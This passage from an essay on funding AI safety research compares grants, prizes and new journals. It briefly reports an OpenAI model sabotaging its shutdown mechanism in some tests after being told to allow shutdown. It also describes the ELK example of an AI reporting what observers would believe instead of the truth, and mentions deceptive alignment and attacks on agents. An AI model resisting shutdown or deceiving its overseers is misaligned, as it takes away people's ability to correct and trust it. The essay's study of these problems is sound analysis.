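Even a grant with high additionality fails if no suitable researcher wants it. In "The Elasticity of Science" (2020), Kyle Myers studied calls in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money for a particular topic. He measured how close each topic was to scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. Scientists strongly preferred calls close to what they already did. From this he estimated, as mentioned earlier, that a 30% change of direction takes about $4 million of expected funding.

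The largest Alignment Project grant is worth about $1.3 million, so if one applicant in ten succeeded, each applicant's expected funding would be about $130,000. If changes in research direction are proportional to expected funding, that is enough to change a scientist's direction by about 1%. Even if AI researchers change direction more easily than biologists, they would have to do so far more easily for such grants to turn a specialist in image recognition into a specialist in AI deception.

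AISI may have found a partial way around the problem. It organises its research questions by discipline, so that a cryptographer or game theorist can look for one that suits their existing skills. Funding researchers to apply familiar methods to new questions should be cheaper than funding them to learn new methods.

Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted calls seemed to be more productive, which might more than make up for the extra money needed to attract them.

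### Long grants and short ones

The length of a grant may matter as much as its topic. In "Incentives and Creativity" (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds researchers for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly forgiving at the first review. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health is shorter, pays for a specific project, and is hard to renew without results.

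The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied on ordinary grants, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they would have without the appointment, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had about 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect an increase in both hits and flops if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

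Some of the difference could come from selection, because HHMI tries to choose exceptional people and may have noticed promise that doesn't show up in publication records. HHMI's terms also differed from NIH's in several ways, so a funder can't learn from the study whether to offer more years, more freedom or more patience. Citations also don't measure whether research makes AI safer.

Still, the result fits the earlier example with a hundred researchers, where less frequent reviews kept more people on the hard problem. NSF's safety programme allowed projects of up to four years, but AI Forge is moving toward shorter timescales. Manifund reports that its second round offers about $1.5 million for one year, and DARPA plans to revise its list of problems every six months. That may suit work on agents, which change quickly, but a researcher with one year of money would be unwise to start a project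 that might take three.

### What it costs to have many funders

Applicants and reviewers repeat a lot of work when there are many funders. One new scheme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33 of them with a total of $1 million. If each application took 20 hours, applicants would have spent about 11,600 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Funders can reduce this repetition by sharing application forms. Lightcone Commons already accepts applications first sent to grantmaking.ai or Manifund.

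Adding decision-makers can also make decisions harder to carry out. SFF's 2026 round had three tracks and two donors. The head of the organisation that runs the round later acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. That organisation now consults nine others about disputed grants, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, which do safety research. These two know the field well but might be giving opinions on their competitors.

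New funders need people who can judge technical proposals, and such people are scarce. Manifund has the equivalent of about two full-time staff. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had named no successor and announced no winners from its three calls for proposals that year. Joint calls, like the one on interactions between AI systems, let funders share experts, but they can also bring a company back in as a sponsor.

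Another weakness of public funding is that governments can change what it can support, as the US government did when it began checking grants for certain words. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher who studies whether chatbots discriminate could find it no easier to work with such a government than with a company.

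Funding from several countries offers some protection, since a topic that one government dislikes may interest another. The Alignment Project's backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, and its first grants went to researchers in eight countries. But every project had to fit AISI's two goals, so the arrangement protects researchers less from AISI's view of which topics matter than from budget cuts in a single country.

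## Prizes and new journals as a remedy

A prize lets grant-makers pay for good work once it is done, instead of guessing who will do it. This might suit unusual ideas, which Open Philanthropy worried it lacked the expertise to judge in advance, and unknown researchers, who have no reputation for a funder to rely on. But entrants have to do the work without knowing whether they will be paid.

### Who can afford to enter

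Suppose a funder offers a $50,000 prize for work that takes three months, and five people enter with equal chances of winning. Each would win $10,000 on average. Entering costs $9,000 for anyone who has to give up $6,000 of wages and rent $3,000 of computing power.

| Entrant | Cost of entering | Average gain | What happens if they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher with a salary and free computing power | $0 | $10,000 | Nothing |
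| Person with savings | $9,000 | $1,000 | Loses $9,000 |
| Person without savings | $9,000 | $1,000 | Can't enter, having no way to pay in advance |

Five grants of $9,000 would cost the funder $45,000, a little less than the prize, and all of these people could take part. But the funder would have to know which five to support. If 50 people applied and it couldn't identify the right five, it would have to support all 50 to be sure of including them, which would cost $450,000. A prize is better in that case if people know their own chances, because most of those with little chance of winning won't enter.

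A funder could cover the costs of a few promising entrants, but it would then face the grant-maker's problem of choosing whom to fund, on a smaller scale.

### Finding the winner among the entries

Prize judges have to recognise success, even though they don't have to predict it. Suppose 200 people each propose a way to prevent deceptive alignment, and only one proposal would work. The judges have an 80% chance of accepting the good proposal and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each bad one. They will accept about ten bad proposals, so over many contests only about one accepted proposal in 13 would work. If they had a test that wrongly passed only one bad proposal in 1,000, about four in five accepted proposals would work.

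People who want to make AI more capable often have a test that computers can score. ARC Prize, for example, rewards programs that solve visual puzzles. In 2025 it received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, which was manageable because computers did the scoring. Nobody won the grand prize that year, but everyone could see that the best entry had scored 24%.

Neglected safety problems often lack a clear test of success, which is partly why researchers neglect them. A prize for work on deceptive alignment therefore has the same weakness as a conference that rewards benchmark scores. The organisers can either choose a measurable substitute for the problem or rely on judges' opinions.

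### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, offered prizes for ways to elicit latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. People want the system to report that the diamond is gone, but training might instead teach it to say whatever someone watching the camera would believe.

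The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that worked on every counterexample the center had already listed. Judges could reject a proposal by showing that it failed on one of them. This was a clever way to judge theoretical work because a proposal could win without solving the whole problem.

Some entrants suggested rewarding a system whose answers varied more, since an honest system would distinguish situations that look identical on camera. But a dishonest system could vary its answers at random. Others suggested penalising a system that changed its answers abruptly when its internal picture of the world had changed only slightly. The center replied that the picture might consist of sentences, where a small change such as adding "not" can greatly change the meaning.

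The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It was pleased with the quality of the proposals, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. It admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. On its site, the center later described a different open problem, formalising the "presumption of independence", as central to its approach.

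The contest may have done more to find people than solutions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $20,000 prize for Sam Marks, who now works on alignment at Anthropic. One participant recalled weekend retreats about the problem and many junior researchers using it to test whether theoretical work suited them. Some of them would presumably have entered the field anyway. The contest didn't attract only unknowns, since the center would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he hadn't been on its board.

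Entrants also faced a risk. One person who commented on the prize announcement was afraid of working for a long time and then finding that the contest had ended.

### Three more safety prizes

NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a grand prize of $100,000 and $150,000 in smaller prizes for important tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants had a clear target because judges could compare the scores of models of different sizes, but judges still had to decide whether a task was important. The contest received over 80 entries in 2022 and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, but no second prizes or grand prize.

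Whether entrants were paid depended on the sponsor as well as the judges. The FTX Future Fund was supposed to provide the prize money, but it collapsed two weeks after the contest closed. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $49,500 to support the prize.

*Inverse Scaling*, a paper that came out of the contest, used the 11 winning datasets to identify four possible causes of the effect. One is that models tend to repeat memorised text instead of following instructions. One winning task, hindsight neglect, required models to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models did worse on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so at least one of the real flaws found through the prize didn't need a safety researcher to fix it.

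The AI Alignment Awards set more theoretical problems. Entrants wrote about 500 words on how to prevent models from learning the wrong goal, or on how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off. The organisers mainly wanted to find newcomers. They advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 towards the contest on switching agents off, so this prize didn't give researchers a source of funding independent of the field's largest donor.

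Seven of the 118 entries to the AI Alignment Awards won between $5,000 and $16,000, according to the contest's results. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for two theorems about why useful agents may try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. He proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. He later published the theorems in a philosophy journal and worked with colleagues to test the proposal on simple agents. This is a good result for $16,000, though he may have done the later work without the prize.

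John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that an entry that won $11,000 wasn't particularly promising as a proposal but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Rewarding understanding makes sense if the aim is to find researchers, but it makes the result depend heavily on the judges.

Critics complained about this when the organisers announced the contest. One pointed out that the judges had hardly any first-author papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and thought established researchers would find the panel odd. Another associated Wentworth and Nate Soares, a second judge, with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. The organisers replied that few people had thought hard about these problems, and that the problems weren't yet defined well enough for precise grading. Their reply is reasonable,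 but without precise grading, entrants had to convince a small committee, as grant applicants do.

The Center for AI Safety avoided much of this difficulty with SafeBench, a $250,000 competition for new safety benchmarks. Its *USD250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* gave entrants 11 months, until February 2025, and named Schmidt Sciences as the sponsor. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries and eight winners.

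One of the $50,000 prizes went to AgentDojo, which measures how well AI agents resist attacks. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* says the benchmark's creators had already presented it at NeurIPS 2024, so this prize rewarded existing work. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes another first-prize winner, Cybench, a test of hacking ability that researchers built at Stanford. Both benchmarks are useful, but universities already reward people for producing them.

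### What the safety prizes bought

In 2023 Open Philanthropy also offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), and six winners shared $225,000 (EA Forum, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). This was a sensible step for a dominant funder, although Open Philanthropy could decide which criticism of its own views to reward.

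| Prize | Results | Entries | Money awarded | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | $1,400 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 2022 | Over 80 | $55,000 | Under $700 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2023 | 118 | About $66,000 | $560 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 2023 | 135 | $225,000 | $1,700 |
| SafeBench | 2025 | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | Over $2,500 |

The average entrant would have earned a decent wage for a few days' work on a short proposal but very little for months of work on a benchmark. People enter for other reasons too, such as interest or the hope of a job, and some submit work they have already done.

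The contests that asked people to find or measure a failure produced more usable results than those that asked for a solution, partly because a judge can rerun an example of misbehaviour but can't easily check a claim that a model will never misbehave. In 2025 OpenAI invited people to look for safety flaws in gpt-oss, its models with downloadable weights. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports more than 600 submissions. Another group offered a "misalignment bounty" for new examples of agents pursuing unintended aims, like the OpenAI model that sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 tests after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

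Prizes can also lose their appeal. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, who ran the AI Alignment Prize for writing on alignment from 2017 to 2019, were delighted with the first round and tripled the planned awards to $15,000 (*From Announcement*). LessWrong's history of the prize gives 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for the four rounds, and mentions the prize's low prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. In the comments on the last round's *Announcement*, a past entrant suggested that the winners' polished work had discouraged people who felt they couldn't match it.

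### Do prizes make a topic grow?

The evidence about established scientific prizes is much better. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes and 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They linked each prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers. They then matched each of these topics with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way for ten years before the prize, based on six measures that included papers, citations and the number of new researchers.

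They measured the difference after the prize as

Δ = log(Y) − log(Ỹ)

where Y is the size of the prizewinning topic and Ỹ is the average for its five matches. After ten years Δ was about 0.335 for papers, so prizewinning topics produced e^0.335 − 1, or 40%, more papers than their matches. They also attracted 37% more newcomers and 47% more of their discipline's most-cited scientists.

This doesn't prove that the prizes caused the growth, and Jin and colleagues don't claim that it does. A prize committee might recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before publication counts show it. Extra funding doesn't seem to explain the growth, since grants for prizewinning topics stayed flat after the prize, but the funding data came only from the US National Institutes of Health.

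Results also varied a lot around the average. Only 60% of the topics grew more than their matches, compared with about 50% expected if prizes made no difference. A donor who creates a single prize for a neglected problem can't be confident that it will work.

Jin and colleagues found that growth was larger when the winner's work on the topic was recent and when the prize belonged to a single discipline. Prize money made little difference, predicting only a 1.9% increase in citation growth after they allowed for other features of the prize. A respected annual award for recent work on deskilling, for example, might therefore do more than a larger one-off prize. But that respect takes time to build, as the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize discovered.

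### When more entrants help

Organisers usually want as many entrants as possible, but a large field can discourage people because each has less chance of winning. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined this with 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers solve problems for money and rankings. TopCoder split the entrants into groups of up to 20 and gave each group the same problems, so the researchers could compare how groups of different sizes did on the same problem, after allowing for skill.

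Each extra competitor lowered the average score by about five points, on problems typically worth 250 to 1,000. But a contest organiser cares mostly about the best entry. An extra competitor lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on problems that needed only one kind of knowledge, and raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several kinds, where it was harder to tell which approach would win.

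Later theory suggests that having more rivals doesn't discourage every entrant. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* shows that very expert entrants may respond by working harder, because they expect to need a better entry to win.

Nobody knows which approach to deceptive alignment will work, so by this logic a contest should be open to everyone. But the programmers had 75 minutes per contest and a computer checked their answers, while entrants to a safety prize may work for months and judges have to read every entry. Extra entrants also help only if they try different things. The Alignment Research Center was surprised by how similar the 197 proposals it received were, so the last hundred probably added much less than the first hundred.

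### Matching the prize to the failure

A prize for reaching a fixed target suits research on misuse and on unreliable behaviour with unusual inputs, because organisers can score each entry on a secret set of jailbreaks or strange road signs. They need to update the test as attackers change their methods, or they will repeat the mistake of the adversarial example papers and reward defences that only work under artificial rules.

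Organisers could also set a target for deceptive alignment by training model organisms with hidden aims and paying whoever discovers them. The judges would know the right answers because they would have chosen the aims. However, a method that finds planted aims might miss aims that developed by accident, so success would be encouraging but would not prove that the method works on those.

Gradual harm to users is a better subject for a prize for past work. A study of deskilling might take five years, and a committee can wait to see whether other researchers confirm it. The researchers need salaries in the meantime, so such a prize would have to accompany long grants. The same applies to theories of alignment whose value is unclear at first. But Jin and colleagues' findings suggest that a committee shouldn't wait decades.

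A prize for negative results would be most useful for methods that many people already rely on, such as sparse autoencoders before 2025. Entrants should have to share their code and data, show that the experiment could have detected a benefit if there was one, and explain why people expected the method to work. Without the last condition, someone could win the prize by carefully testing ideas that nobody had believed in.

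### New places to publish

A prize pays a few winners once, but researchers need publications throughout their careers. Some people therefore want to change where alignment research appears and how reviewers judge it.

ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research, brought about 120 people together in 2024. Its organisers then tried to turn some of the work into formal publications. *Proceedings of ILIAD* explains that alignment had nothing like an academic journal, and that journals had helped fields such as game theory grow. The organisers wanted a venue that combined the strengths of academia and the alignment community.

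The journal's first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, though its editors thought two months should be the limit. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The issue was a useful trial, but it was too small to have changed many careers, given that Chalkidis and Søgaard counted over 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025.

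Another group has announced a journal dedicated to alignment. *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* proposes to pay reviewers, credit them by name, have them write a summary of each paper, and automate some of the work. The group was still recruiting authors, reviewers and editors at the time.

*An Alignment Journal Features and Policies* argues plausibly that workshops are expensive to attend, filter quality poorly and don't provide the formal publications that academics need. It adds that online forums are much faster, but only the most popular posts reliably get close attention from experts, who generally earn nothing for it. Paying reviewers should help more work get that attention. But publishing in the journal won't help a doctoral student get a job unless hiring committees respect it, and they have little reason to respect a new journal until good researchers publish there.

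A specialist journal could also narrow the range of problems the field studies. Reviewers who share a theory of which problems matter might accept elegant work on that theory and reject a study of chatbot addiction as irrelevant, just as a conference might reject the study for lacking a benchmark.

### Reviewing the method before the result

Journals can also agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result. In this system, called registered reports, reviewers assess the question and the planned method, and the journal promises to publish approved studies whatever they find. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but such a large gap suggests that many negative results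 normally go unpublished.

With registered reports, reviewers assess a study's plan before the work begins and the paper once it is finished. A NeurIPS workshop tried a similar system in 2020, but the main machine-learning conferences still review only finished papers. Registered reports would especially help a student who wants to spend four months testing whether chatbot users lose skills, because the student would know before starting that a finding of no change was publishable. Registered reports suit exploratory work less well, because a researcher looking for unknown patterns inside a model can't say in advance what to test. Reviewing twice also takes time, and a model may be out of date before the second review.

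Journals could also give more credit for replication. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless laboratories still took over when replications earned half the credit of new findings, so journals may achieve little by just agreeing to publish replications. Hiring committees and funders would have to value them too.

Research also needs people to check it. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that the number of scientific publications published worldwide each year rose from just under 4 million in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024, while the number of reviewers failed to keep pace. It warns that research written with AI could make the shortage much worse. The center has responded with a contest for quicker ways to assess which findings will hold up. This suits a prize because judges can compare each prediction with the result of repeating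 the study.
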